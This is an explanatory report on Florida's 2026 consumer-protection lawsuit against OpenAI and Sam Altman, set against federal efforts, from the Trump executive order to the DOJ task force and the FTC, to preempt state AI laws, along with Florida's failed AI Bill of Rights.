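# Florida's 2026 AI enforcement and the dispute over federal preemption

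## What preemption is and who the parties are

On June 1, 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused them of selling ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its dangers. Six months earlier, President Donald Trump had signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws. A state governed by Republicans is therefore suing a leading American AI company while a Republican president tries to keep states from regulating the industry. The two efforts may conflict less than they appear to, because Florida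 relies on old laws that cover every business, and much of its case concerns protecting children, which Trump told his advisers to leave to the states when they draft a federal AI law.

### When federal law displaces state law

American states can legislate without the federal government's permission. They have a general power to govern, which lawyers call the police power, and they use it to protect health, safety and welfare. Most of the law on fraud, dangerous products and careless conduct comes from this power.

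The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, limits that power. It makes the Constitution, the federal laws made under it and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and it requires state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts with them. The country's first charter, the Articles of Confederation, had no such clause. According to the GPO's *Article VI Supreme Law* (2022), a chapter of the federal government's annotated Constitution, federal statutes then did not bind state courts unless the state legislature passed a law to implement them.

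Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law under this clause. The clause does not list presidential orders, and Trump's order does not declare any state law void. Instead, he told federal lawyers to sue, agencies to look for existing statutes that could preempt state law, and advisers to draft a new statute for Congress.

Congress's intent decides most preemption disputes, and Congress can show that intent in several ways. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express, field and conflict preemption.

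In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not legislate on some matter. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". When a state tried to enforce guidelines on how airlines advertise their fares, the Supreme Court held that the act barred it from doing so. Congress can also write a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force.

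In field preemption, courts infer that Congress left no room for state law, even though no statute says so, because federal regulation of a subject is so thorough or the federal interest in it so dominant. The standard example is the registration of foreign nationals. Pennsylvania required them to register with the state, pay a fee and carry an identity card. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that the federal registration law displaced Pennsylvania's. Under field preemption, even a state law that agrees with federal law is preempted. In 2012 the Court applied the same reasoning to an Arizona law that made it a state crime to violate the federal registration requirement.

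Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with a particular federal law. Sometimes nobody could obey both laws. The Court's example is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on selling avocados with less than 8%, which would leave a grocer with no avocado to sell lawfully. In other cases a company could obey both laws, but the state law would frustrate what Congress was trying to do. In 2000 the Court blocked a claim that Honda had negligently designed a car without a driver's-side airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Court held that the claim would defeat that policy. In 2011 it let a similar claim about a Mazda seatbelt go ahead, because giving carmakers a choice of belts had not been an important federal aim.

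Those two car cases show how much can depend on a judge's reading of federal purposes. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects this "obstacle" form of preemption altogether, and in 2020 Justice Neil Gorsuch joined his call to abandon it. Theirs was still a minority view when Adkins and his co-authors wrote. States can also invoke a presumption, which courts have often applied, that Congress did not mean to displace their police power unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". But Adkins and his co-authors found that the Supreme Court invokes this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply to express preemption.

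### Ordinary and complete preemption

A company that believes federal law protects it from a state claim will usually raise that protection as a defense, which is called ordinary preemption. A state court can decide it like any other defense, and if the company is right, the claim fails. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the term in an employee-benefits case to distinguish this defense from complete preemption.

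Under complete preemption, which is much rarer, a federal statute turns a state claim into a federal one, even if the plaintiff never mentions federal law. The defendant can then move the case from state to federal court, a step called removal.

Beneficial National Bank v. Anderson, a 2003 Supreme Court decision reproduced by FindLaw, shows when preemption lets a defendant move a state-law case to federal court. Twenty-six taxpayers who had borrowed against their expected tax refunds sued a national bank in an Alabama court for charging excessive interest, citing only Alabama law. The bank removed the case to federal court, and the Supreme Court allowed it. One section of the National Bank Act caps the interest that national banks may charge. The majority reasoned that this cap alone would have given the bank a complete federal defense but no right to leave state court. Another section, though,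 sets out the borrower's remedy and how to claim it, and the Court had long read the act as providing the only cause of action for usury against a national bank. The taxpayers' claim therefore had to be federal, because no state claim of that kind existed.

Until then the Court had found complete preemption under only two statutes, one on labor contracts and one on employee benefits. (Congress can also expressly authorize removal of state claims, as it did for nuclear accidents.) Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Thomas, dissented because he thought even the bank case went too far. He argued that an invalid state claim is still a state claim, which a state court can dismiss.

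OpenAI removed Florida's case to federal court, and a federal judge sent it back. Mealey's, in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), reported on September 10 that the judge had found no complete preemption. The ruling settles only which court hears the suit, so OpenAI can still argue before the state judge that federal law defeats Florida's claims through ordinary preemption.

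### What a state can do about AI

A state's most visible option is to pass an AI-specific law, meaning a statute or rule written to regulate AI systems or their developers. Trump's order cites one example, a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination".

A state can also apply generally applicable law, which covers all businesses or persons. A ban on deceptive advertising, for example, applies to chatbot companies and car dealers alike, even if the legislators who voted for it never thought about chatbots. Florida's suit relies on this kind of law. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer-protection statute.

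Whether a state law is general or aimed at one industry can matter in a preemption dispute. In Oneok v. Learjet (2015), natural gas pipeline companies argued that federal control of interstate gas wholesaling shielded them from state antitrust claims. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the state's antitrust law applied to all businesses, not just gas companies. Adkins and his co-authors conclude only that general laws are more likely to fall outside a preempted field in certain contexts. General laws can still be preempted, as happened with the claim over Honda's missing airbag, which rested on general tort law.

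Trump's order refers throughout to "State AI laws" but never defines the phrase. A Colorado statute about algorithms plainly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a decades-old consumer statute becomes a "State AI law" when an attorney general uses it against a chatbot.

Finally, a state can obtain a court order or settlement that works like a new rule for a company, without a vote by the legislature. A judge who finds that a company has broken a general law can order it to change its product. A company that wants to avoid trial can promise the same changes in a settlement, which a court may then enforce.

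Florida asked for such an order in September, when it sought a temporary injunction, which restrains a party before the case is decided. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the request as one that would stop OpenAI from building new AI models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. The order would be narrower than a statute because it would bind only OpenAI, but it could also reach beyond Florida. A judge could limit a rule about minors to the state, but a model that OpenAI may not build is unavailable to customers everywhere in the country. In his order, Trump objects that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders, and this suit comes closest to doing so, even though it relies on old, general law.

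### The plaintiff and the defendants

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, who represents it in court and can sue a company in the public interest without waiting for an injured customer to come forward. Florida's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the attorney general does not depend on the governor to stay in office. Uthmeier, however, was Governor Ron DeSantis's chief of staff before DeSantis appointed him in 2025 to fill a vacancy. DeSantis supports the lawsuit politically but is not a party to it.

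The plaintiff is the Florida Attorney General's Office, Department of Legal Affairs. In its *Complaint* (2026), the office cites its authority to enforce FDUTPA and to bring common-law claims, such as negligence, which rest on judge-made law. It filed in the Tenth Judicial Circuit, a state trial court, in Highlands County. The office disclaims any federal claim and explains that it cites federal statutes only to show public policy and standards of conduct. This disclaimer could help it oppose any attempt to remove the case to federal court.

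The six defendants are Altman and five OpenAI entities. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and has since added for-profit companies under it, most recently through a restructuring completed in October 2025. Florida describes the defendants' roles as follows.

| Defendant | Role, according to Florida |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.) | Nonprofit parent; governs the organization, sets its safety mission and publishes the policies for its models |
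| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company; builds, markets and distributes ChatGPT |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Subsidiary of OpenAI Group; develops ChatGPT commercially and manages subscriptions |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Subsidiary of OpenAI Group; owns the core intellectual property |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive; personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment |

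Naming all five spares Florida from guessing which of them a court would hold responsible for a safety policy or a sales pitch. The claim against Altman is more ambitious because the office wants him to pay personally. It alleges that he approved the conduct in question and chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

None of the defendants is based in Florida. The companies are Delaware companies headquartered in San Francisco, and Altman lives in California. To show that a Florida court has power over them, the Florida Attorney General's Office points to ChatGPT's users in the state. It says there are millions, including thousands in Highlands County and tens of thousands of children under 13 across Florida.

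### Timeline

The timeline below runs from Trump's order to Florida's request for an injunction. The January and March entries are deadlines in the order, counted from the day he signed it.

- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws.
- January 10, 2026: Deadline for the US attorney general to create the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department group whose job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
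- March 11, 2026: Deadline for the Commerce Department to publish its evaluation of state AI laws and identify the "onerous" ones.
- April 9, 2026: Uthmeier announces an investigation of OpenAI on X, as Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, reports.
- April 21, 2026: The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), announces a criminal inquiry, after prosecutors review the chat logs of the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.
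- June 1, 2026: Uthmeier's office files the civil suit in Highlands County.
- July 13, 2026: The case is now before Judge Aileen Cannon in federal court in Fort Pierce, according to Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*.
- July 14, 2026: Mealey's, in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), reports Florida's motion for remand, an order returning the case to state court. Florida calls the arguments for federal court "frivolous".
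- September 10, 2026: Mealey's reports that the federal judge has sent the case back.
- September 28, 2026: Florida asks the Highlands County court for the temporary injunction, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026).

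## How the Trump administration tries to limit state AI laws

Trump signed the December 2025 executive order after Congress had twice declined to stop states from regulating AI. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress later left a similar provision out of the annual defense bill, according to an analysis of the order by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Without a new law, Trump had to work through agencies that already had some power over states or AI companies. He told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list objectionable state laws and restrict broadband funding. He also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for ways to override state rules.

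### The case for one national rule

AI companies sell much the same product in every state, but S&P Global reported that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Small companies may struggle to keep up with all of these laws, while large ones can pay lawyers to do it. The White House therefore argues in the order that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" burdens start-ups most.

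Trump also describes a race with foreign adversaries for supremacy in AI, and China is the obvious rival. On this view, a state that slows an American developer harms the whole country's security, and its legislators have little reason to take that harm into account.

The argument from interstate commerce is stronger, because it holds even if a state's rule is sensible. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a state that dictates how to train it sets policy for people who cannot vote in that state. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states' power is limited even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Trump also complains that laws against "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups.

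The commerce argument could fail in court. Ropes & Gray point out that the Supreme Court does not strike down a state law merely because it affects other states. In 2023, the Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise most of those pigs in other states. A commerce challenge is most likely to succeed against a law that favors in-state businesses, which most state AI laws do not do. Courts have also upheld state rules on internet content when a company could comply by changing what it offered inside the state, and AI companies may find it even easier to vary their products by location.

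The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) also gave a political reply on behalf of 21 attorneys general, not including Uthmeier. It argued that states have long tried out policies that Congress later copied, and that they are filling a gap Congress has left.

The reply about location does not work for rules on training, since OpenAI could not sensibly train a separate model for Florida. The argument for one national rule therefore has considerable force against Florida's request to stop OpenAI from building new models, but little against a state fraud claim.

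### Why the order cannot preempt state law

Trump's order cannot displace state AI laws in the way he wants, because only a federal statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under authority from Congress, can do that. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies that they must keep obeying state AI laws until a court invalidates them.

Two passages in the order make it even less useful in court. In one, Trump says he does not intend to create a right that a party could enforce, so OpenAI cannot defend itself in Florida by citing the order alone. In the other, he tells his administration to act "until such a national standard exists". This implies that no national standard exists yet, so there is little for a state law to conflict with. According to Ropes & Gray, a court might also take Congress's two refusals as a sign that Congress did not mean to bar states from regulating AI.

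In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI acknowledged that preempting state laws would take an act of Congress. It also asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Florida could quote the acknowledgment if OpenAI argued that Trump's AI policy already overrides state law. But a lobbying letter does not bind a court, and OpenAI could still argue that an older federal statute blocks a particular claim.

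### The AI Litigation Task Force

Trump told the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. He suggested three grounds: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". Even on the third ground, a judge must find that the state law violates federal law before blocking it.

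The Justice Department already had the powers it needed for this work. Federal law lets it appear in any state or federal court to protect the interests of the United States, and it can sue a state directly to stop enforcement of an unlawful statute. The department set up the Task Force on January 9, 2026, and was the only agency to meet its deadline under the order, according to a June commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group.

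Its first target was Colorado, the only state whose AI law Trump singled out in the order. The law would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in high-risk uses of AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9. On April 24, the Justice Department filed its own complaint in the case, in the federal district court for Colorado. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) called this the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law.

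In its announcement, the Justice Department alleged that Colorado had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. It argued that the state required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". This argument doesn't depend on a federal AI statute, which doesn't exist, but it works only against laws about discrimination.

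On the day of the federal filing, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation counts the case as the Task Force's first win and reports that the court fully blocked enforcement three days later. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the law firm Jenner & Block describes only an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a motion that xAI had not yet filed. Neither account mentions a ruling on whether the law was constitutional. On May 14, Colorado repealed the law and enacted a revised version.

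It is unclear whether the Task Force ran the case. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately answer when asked whether the filing was part of the work Trump had ordered.

In Minnesota, the department took a more cautious approach, and the state kept its law. On May 7, the state enacted a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make nude or sexual images of real people. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed it. An operator of an app or website can face penalties of up to $500,000 even if it did not know what a user was doing. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment.

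On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it argue a point without becoming a party. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, the department said that it shared Minnesota's aim but that the state had gone further than Congress. Federal law on such images applies only to people who act knowingly, excludes matters of public concern, and covers images of adults only if they did not consent. Minnesota's law has none of these limits. The department said the state law could cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also cited Trump's orders and warned states against "excessive measures", but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

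Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban while the case proceeds, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported on September 4. One of his reasons, quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), was that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. That reasoning does not resolve the larger constitutional dispute.

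In both cases a private company sued first and the federal government came in afterwards. The Washington Legal Foundation sees this as a weakness because the department would face more obstacles if it sued alone. To sue in federal court, the government must show an injury of its own. Courts usually let it challenge state laws that contradict federal ones, but Ropes & Gray expects closer scrutiny here because Trump has admitted that no national standard exists. Litigation is also slow, and each suit can challenge only one law.

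Florida's case gives the department another way to limit how states regulate AI. If OpenAI raises preemption as a defense, federal lawyers can file a statement supporting it, even in a state court. The department could argue just that a particular claim, or the order Florida wants against new models, goes too far, without having to prove that Florida's consumer law is invalid in general.

### The Commerce list, broadband money and the FCC

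The limits on broadband money and the FCC's work on AI both depend on the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state AI laws, which was due by March 11. The list had to include at least the laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Commerce could also refer laws to the Task Force. Trump cited as authority the statute that sets out the duties of the department's telecommunications agency.

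States with laws on Commerce's list would lose access to part of their broadband funding, though the list itself would not make any law unenforceable. Its publication would also start a 90-day period within which the FCC would have to open a proceeding on AI. Commerce delayed both steps when it missed its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in April that neither the list nor the funding rules had appeared, and a White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. On June 22 the Washington Legal Foundation reported that Commerce had still published neither, so the FCC's 90-day period had not started.

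The threatened money comes from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund to extend high-speed internet. Trump limited the threat to "non-deployment funds", meaning money that does not go toward building networks. S&P Global put planned deployment spending at roughly $21 billion, so about half the fund could be non-deployment money. A state with a listed law would be ineligible for its share of that money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

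The Supreme Court has long required that conditions on federal grants be clear and have some relation to the grants' purpose. A rule about chatbots has no obvious connection to laying cable in rural counties. Trump anticipated this objection by telling the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting state AI laws could hinder broadband projects and the applications that run on them. A court would have to decide whether that connection is real.

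He also told every federal agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. The conditions could cover any state AI law that conflicts with his policy, even one that Commerce never listed. A state with such a law could keep its money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. This would be effective pressure if agencies used it, because it requires no court ruling and leaves the state law on the books.

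The FCC's task was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Congress has given the commission, which regulates communications, a limited power to preempt state laws that prevent companies from providing "telecommunications service". Ropes & Gray notes that Trump does not explain how this power would extend to AI. A chatbot does not become a telecommunications service just because it reaches its users over telecommunications networks, as almost every online business does.

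The administration's unfinished measures may still have discouraged legislators. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, down from 39 at the same point in 2025, and suggests that federal pressure may be part of the reason. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because four state legislatures, including Texas's, hold no regular session in even-numbered years. White House officials have also phoned Republican state legislators to get bills changed, which Axios described as a "whack-a-mole" substitute for a federal policy.

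None of these federal measures applies easily to Florida's lawsuit, which relies on a general consumer statute. Federal officials can use grant conditions to punish a state for passing or enforcing an AI law, but they would have to stretch the meaning of "AI law" to cover that statute.

### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Trump gave the agency until March 11 to explain when this prohibition preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC missed that deadline too. It issued a proposal on July 1, published on July 7 as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and took comments until July 31.

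The FTC argues that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can. A company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, therefore deceives its customers. In the FTC's view, a company cannot obey a state law that requires such steering without breaking federal law. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI law as an example and said that such a law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict. Courts apply this kind of preemption, called conflict preemption, when nobody could comply with both laws.

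However, the theory depends on companies hiding that they adjust answers. A company that told its customers it adjusts answers to comply with a state's discrimination law probably wouldn't be deceiving anyone, and it could then obey both governments.

The 21 attorneys general dispute an earlier premise, that a model has a natural, neutral output for a state to distort. They argue that developers shape answers throughout, from choosing the training data to the final tuning. Developers already make models refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, and nobody calls those models inaccurate for refusing. The attorneys general also argue that consumers expect a product to comply with the law.

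The attorneys general also deny that the FTC has the power it is using. The commission concedes that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law". Under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it, and the attorneys general say that Congress and the courts should decide whether the act displaces state law. States have enforced their own consumer laws alongside Section 5 for decades, often in cooperation with the commission. Ropes & Gray adds that a court might demand clear authorization from Congress before letting an agency claim such a large role.

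Opposition goes beyond Democratic states. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that the policy would violate the First Amendment by having the commission judge which AI answers are accurate enough. Miller and Whitford (2026) found in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted the plan would work.

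The proposal could still affect companies even if no court accepts the preemption theory. The law firm Spencer Fane warns clients in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* that following a state law would be no defense if the FTC accused them of deception. A cautious company might press a state to change its law, or challenge the law in court, to avoid conflicting demands from the state and the FTC.

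The proposal helps Florida more than it threatens the state. Florida accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's dangers, and the FTC also assumes that AI companies must answer for what they tell customers. One passage could help OpenAI slightly, because the commission says that hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce, do not in themselves violate Section 5. It reasons that they come from technical limits, not a decision to mislead. That would not excuse a company that hid a danger it knew about.

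### What the White House would leave to the states

In the order, Trump told his advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal AI law and barred them from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety. This exception limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress and does not apply to the Task Force or the Commerce review. The Minnesota filing shows that the Justice Department will argue against a state law even when it endorses the law's protective aim. The order also does not address generally applicable consumer and injury law, or a developer's liability for crimes that users commit.

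On March 20, 2026, the White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of legislative recommendations. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. In it, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but to let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws against AI developers, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. It also asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate, and from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models to break the law.

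The recommendations would exempt most of Florida's suit from preemption, since it relies on generally applicable law and much of it concerns children. If Congress adopted them as written, Florida could probably still argue that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT.

Other parts of Florida's campaign are more exposed to preemption. An order that stops OpenAI from building new models would in effect regulate AI development, even though a judge would issue it under an old statute. Claims that blame OpenAI for a user's violence conflict with the White House's recommendation against penalizing developers for third parties' crimes, as would any charges from the criminal inquiry into the Florida State University shooting. The recommendations would also let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws, which include negligence, yet a negligence verdict over a shooting might penalize a developer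 for someone else's crime. The White House did not settle which principle should take priority, so Congress would have to.

### More federal oversight in late 2026

The administration continued to oppose state AI laws through the summer, with the FTC's proposal in July and the Minnesota filing in August. It also became more willing to restrain AI companies itself during those months. The 21 attorneys general noted that the administration had delayed the release of certain models because the models could uncover cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They cited a July statement by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, about a government directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

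In November the Justice Department created a second task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and be the department's main link to a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned whether AI companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

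This change is consistent with the December order, because Trump always wanted the federal government to set the rules. But it weakens one argument against Florida's request to halt new models and strengthens another. Federal officials have themselves suspended access to models, so they cannot easily claim that any such restraint conflicts with national policy, though they can claim more plausibly than before that the decision is theirs to make. To preempt the order Florida seeks, they would still need a statute, or a regulation authorized by statute, that the order would contradict.

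## Why Florida's Republican leaders broke with the White House

Only some of Florida's Republican leaders broke with Trump over AI. Daniel Perez, the speaker of the state House, sided with the White House and twice blocked an AI bill that Governor DeSantis wanted. DeSantis and Uthmeier wanted Florida to regulate anyway. Byron Donalds, the congressman Trump had picked to succeed DeSantis, said in June that he too disagreed with the president. *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America*, a Politico article by Atterbury and Leonard (2026), reports that Florida's leaders pressed harder for AI regulation than those of any other Republican state. But because the bill failed, Florida had to pursue OpenAI under existing laws.

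### DeSantis's case for state authority

DeSantis warned about AI before Trump signed the December 2025 executive order. Florida Politics reported that he said at an event in Jacksonville that the state could not ignore the technology but also could not "turn the reins over to a bunch of tech overlords".

In December 2025, shortly before the order, DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida. The White House had been considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, like the one the US Senate had rejected that summer. DeSantis called such a moratorium an overreach, "putting every state in handcuffs", according to Route Fifty's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* (2025), and suggested it might be unconstitutional. His policy objection is easier to defend than his constitutional one because Congress has power over interstate commerce.

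After Trump signed the order, DeSantis told Politico that he did not believe the administration could restrict states from regulating AI (LexisNexis, 2025). The order itself could not do so, but Florida still risked federal lawsuits and grant conditions.

DeSantis argues that states may regulate AI alongside the federal government, according to The Hill's *Florida GOP ramps up AI crackdown under DeSantis* (2026). He does not oppose federal rules in themselves. Some of his reasons go well beyond consumer protection. At a roundtable in Sarasota on February 4, he criticized enthusiasts who seemed to relish the idea that AI would displace people and eventually run society.

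DeSantis made a more conventional case when he asked the legislature to act. In an April 15 proclamation, he cited parental rights and wrote that Florida had a responsibility to protect its residents, especially minors, from the "dangerous and deceptive practices of large technology companies" (DeSantis, 2026). On this reasoning, regulating AI falls within the state's police power. The argument also comes close to the child-safety exception in Trump's order, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

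### What the AI Bill of Rights would have done

The bill mainly targeted companion chatbots, which imitate friendship or emotional connection. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), a platform would have needed a parent's consent before letting a minor open or keep an account, and would then have had to give the parent some control over it. Platforms would also have had to take reasonable measures to keep their chatbots from producing material harmful to minors.

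Other provisions covered adults as well. Operators of most bots would have had to tell users that they were not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour after that. AI companies could not have sold or disclosed users' personal information without first removing whatever linked it to a person. Businesses would have needed consent to use someone's AI-generated likeness in advertising. The bill also limited the use of AI teaching tools before sixth grade and barred government agencies from buying AI from companies with certain ties to countries such as China.

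Uthmeier's office would have written the detailed rules and enforced them. According to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026), a company would have had 45 days to correct a violation. It could have faced a $50,000 fine if it missed that deadline or if the attorney general considered the violation too serious to wait. A platform that recklessly admitted a minor without parental consent might also have had to pay the minor up to $10,000.

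As an AI-specific law, the bill would have been a much clearer target for the AI Litigation Task Force than Uthmeier's later suit. Its sections on minors were politically safer than its hourly notice requirement, which the Commerce Department might have listed as an unconstitutional disclosure rule. A court might well have upheld a simple notice that a chatbot is not human, but Florida would have had to defend it.

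### How the House stopped it twice

Senator Tom Leek's bill went through the Florida Senate with little opposition. Senators filed it on December 22, eleven days after Trump signed his order, and two committees approved it unanimously. The full Senate passed it 35–2 on March 4, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026).

Both senators who voted no were Republicans, and at least one of them, Erin Grall, wanted a stricter law. She tried and failed to let parents decide in advance whether a school could give their child access to an AI teaching tool. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, instead objected that the bill would add compliance costs "without delivering clear safety benefits", according to WUWF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026).

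The House version was due to go before four committees, but none took it up. Perez said that Washington should set AI policy for the whole country and that the White House would act to protect children "at the right time". The Senate bill died in the House on March 13.

DeSantis tried again a month later by adding AI to a special session on congressional districts. He also asked for public-records exemptions covering investigations of alleged AI harms, six days after Uthmeier announced such an investigation. An hour before the session opened on April 28, he released a video calling technology billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", a reference to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

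The Senate passed the same bill again that day, 37–1. Grall, the only opponent, argued that it would reassure parents without giving them real rights (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). The bill died in a House subcommittee the next day (Florida Senate, 2026). DeSantis accused House Republicans of siding with a "Big Tech cartel".

Perez gave two reasons for refusing the second time. He told members that nobody had filed a House bill on the subject before the session, which explains little, because House members could have filed one. More substantially, he cited Trump's order and said the issue was "bigger than just one state", according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. He added that Florida would have to act if Congress did not, and indicated that the next speaker, Sam Garrison,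 would take up the issue.

Caputo reported that administration officials had also contacted Perez to discourage the bill. His position therefore matched what the White House wanted, but Trump's order did not require it. The order made an exception for child safety, so Perez could have passed the sections on minors and left the rest to the federal government.

Perez and DeSantis had also long feuded over how independent the House should be. In the same special session, Perez blocked the governor's unrelated bill to widen exemptions from school vaccination. Perez probably did want to defer to Trump, but the feud also gave him a local motive to deny DeSantis a victory.

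### The narrower laws that Florida did pass

Florida has enacted several laws against particular uses of AI. In March 2026, DeSantis signed one that made AI-generated child sexual abuse material a second-degree felony. A 2024 law requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the advertiser means to harm a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue.

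Another 2024 law requires a website to check that visitors are adults if a substantial portion of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. A violation counts as an unfair and deceptive trade practice, so the attorney general can use the remedies in the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) and also seek up to $50,000 per violation.

Data center rules had more support in the House than chatbot rules did. The Senate passed SB 484, which addressed how large data centers' electricity and water use affects other customers. By early March, the House had moved similar legislation through two committees but had not held a hearing on the AI Bill of Rights.

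### The criminal investigation

Uthmeier announced his first investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 27 days after the first bill died. Fabbro reported that Uthmeier accused the company of activities that had "hurt kids" and helped bring about the shooting at Florida State University. The criminal inquiry came later, a week before the special session opened.

Both investigations began while DeSantis was still trying to pass the bill, so enforcement did not simply replace legislation. His allies cited the shooting as a reason to pass the bill. The June 1 civil suit looks more like a substitute for it. Atterbury and Leonard note that Uthmeier wants to force OpenAI to get parental consent before collecting data from some of its youngest users, much as the failed bill would have required consent for minors' accounts.

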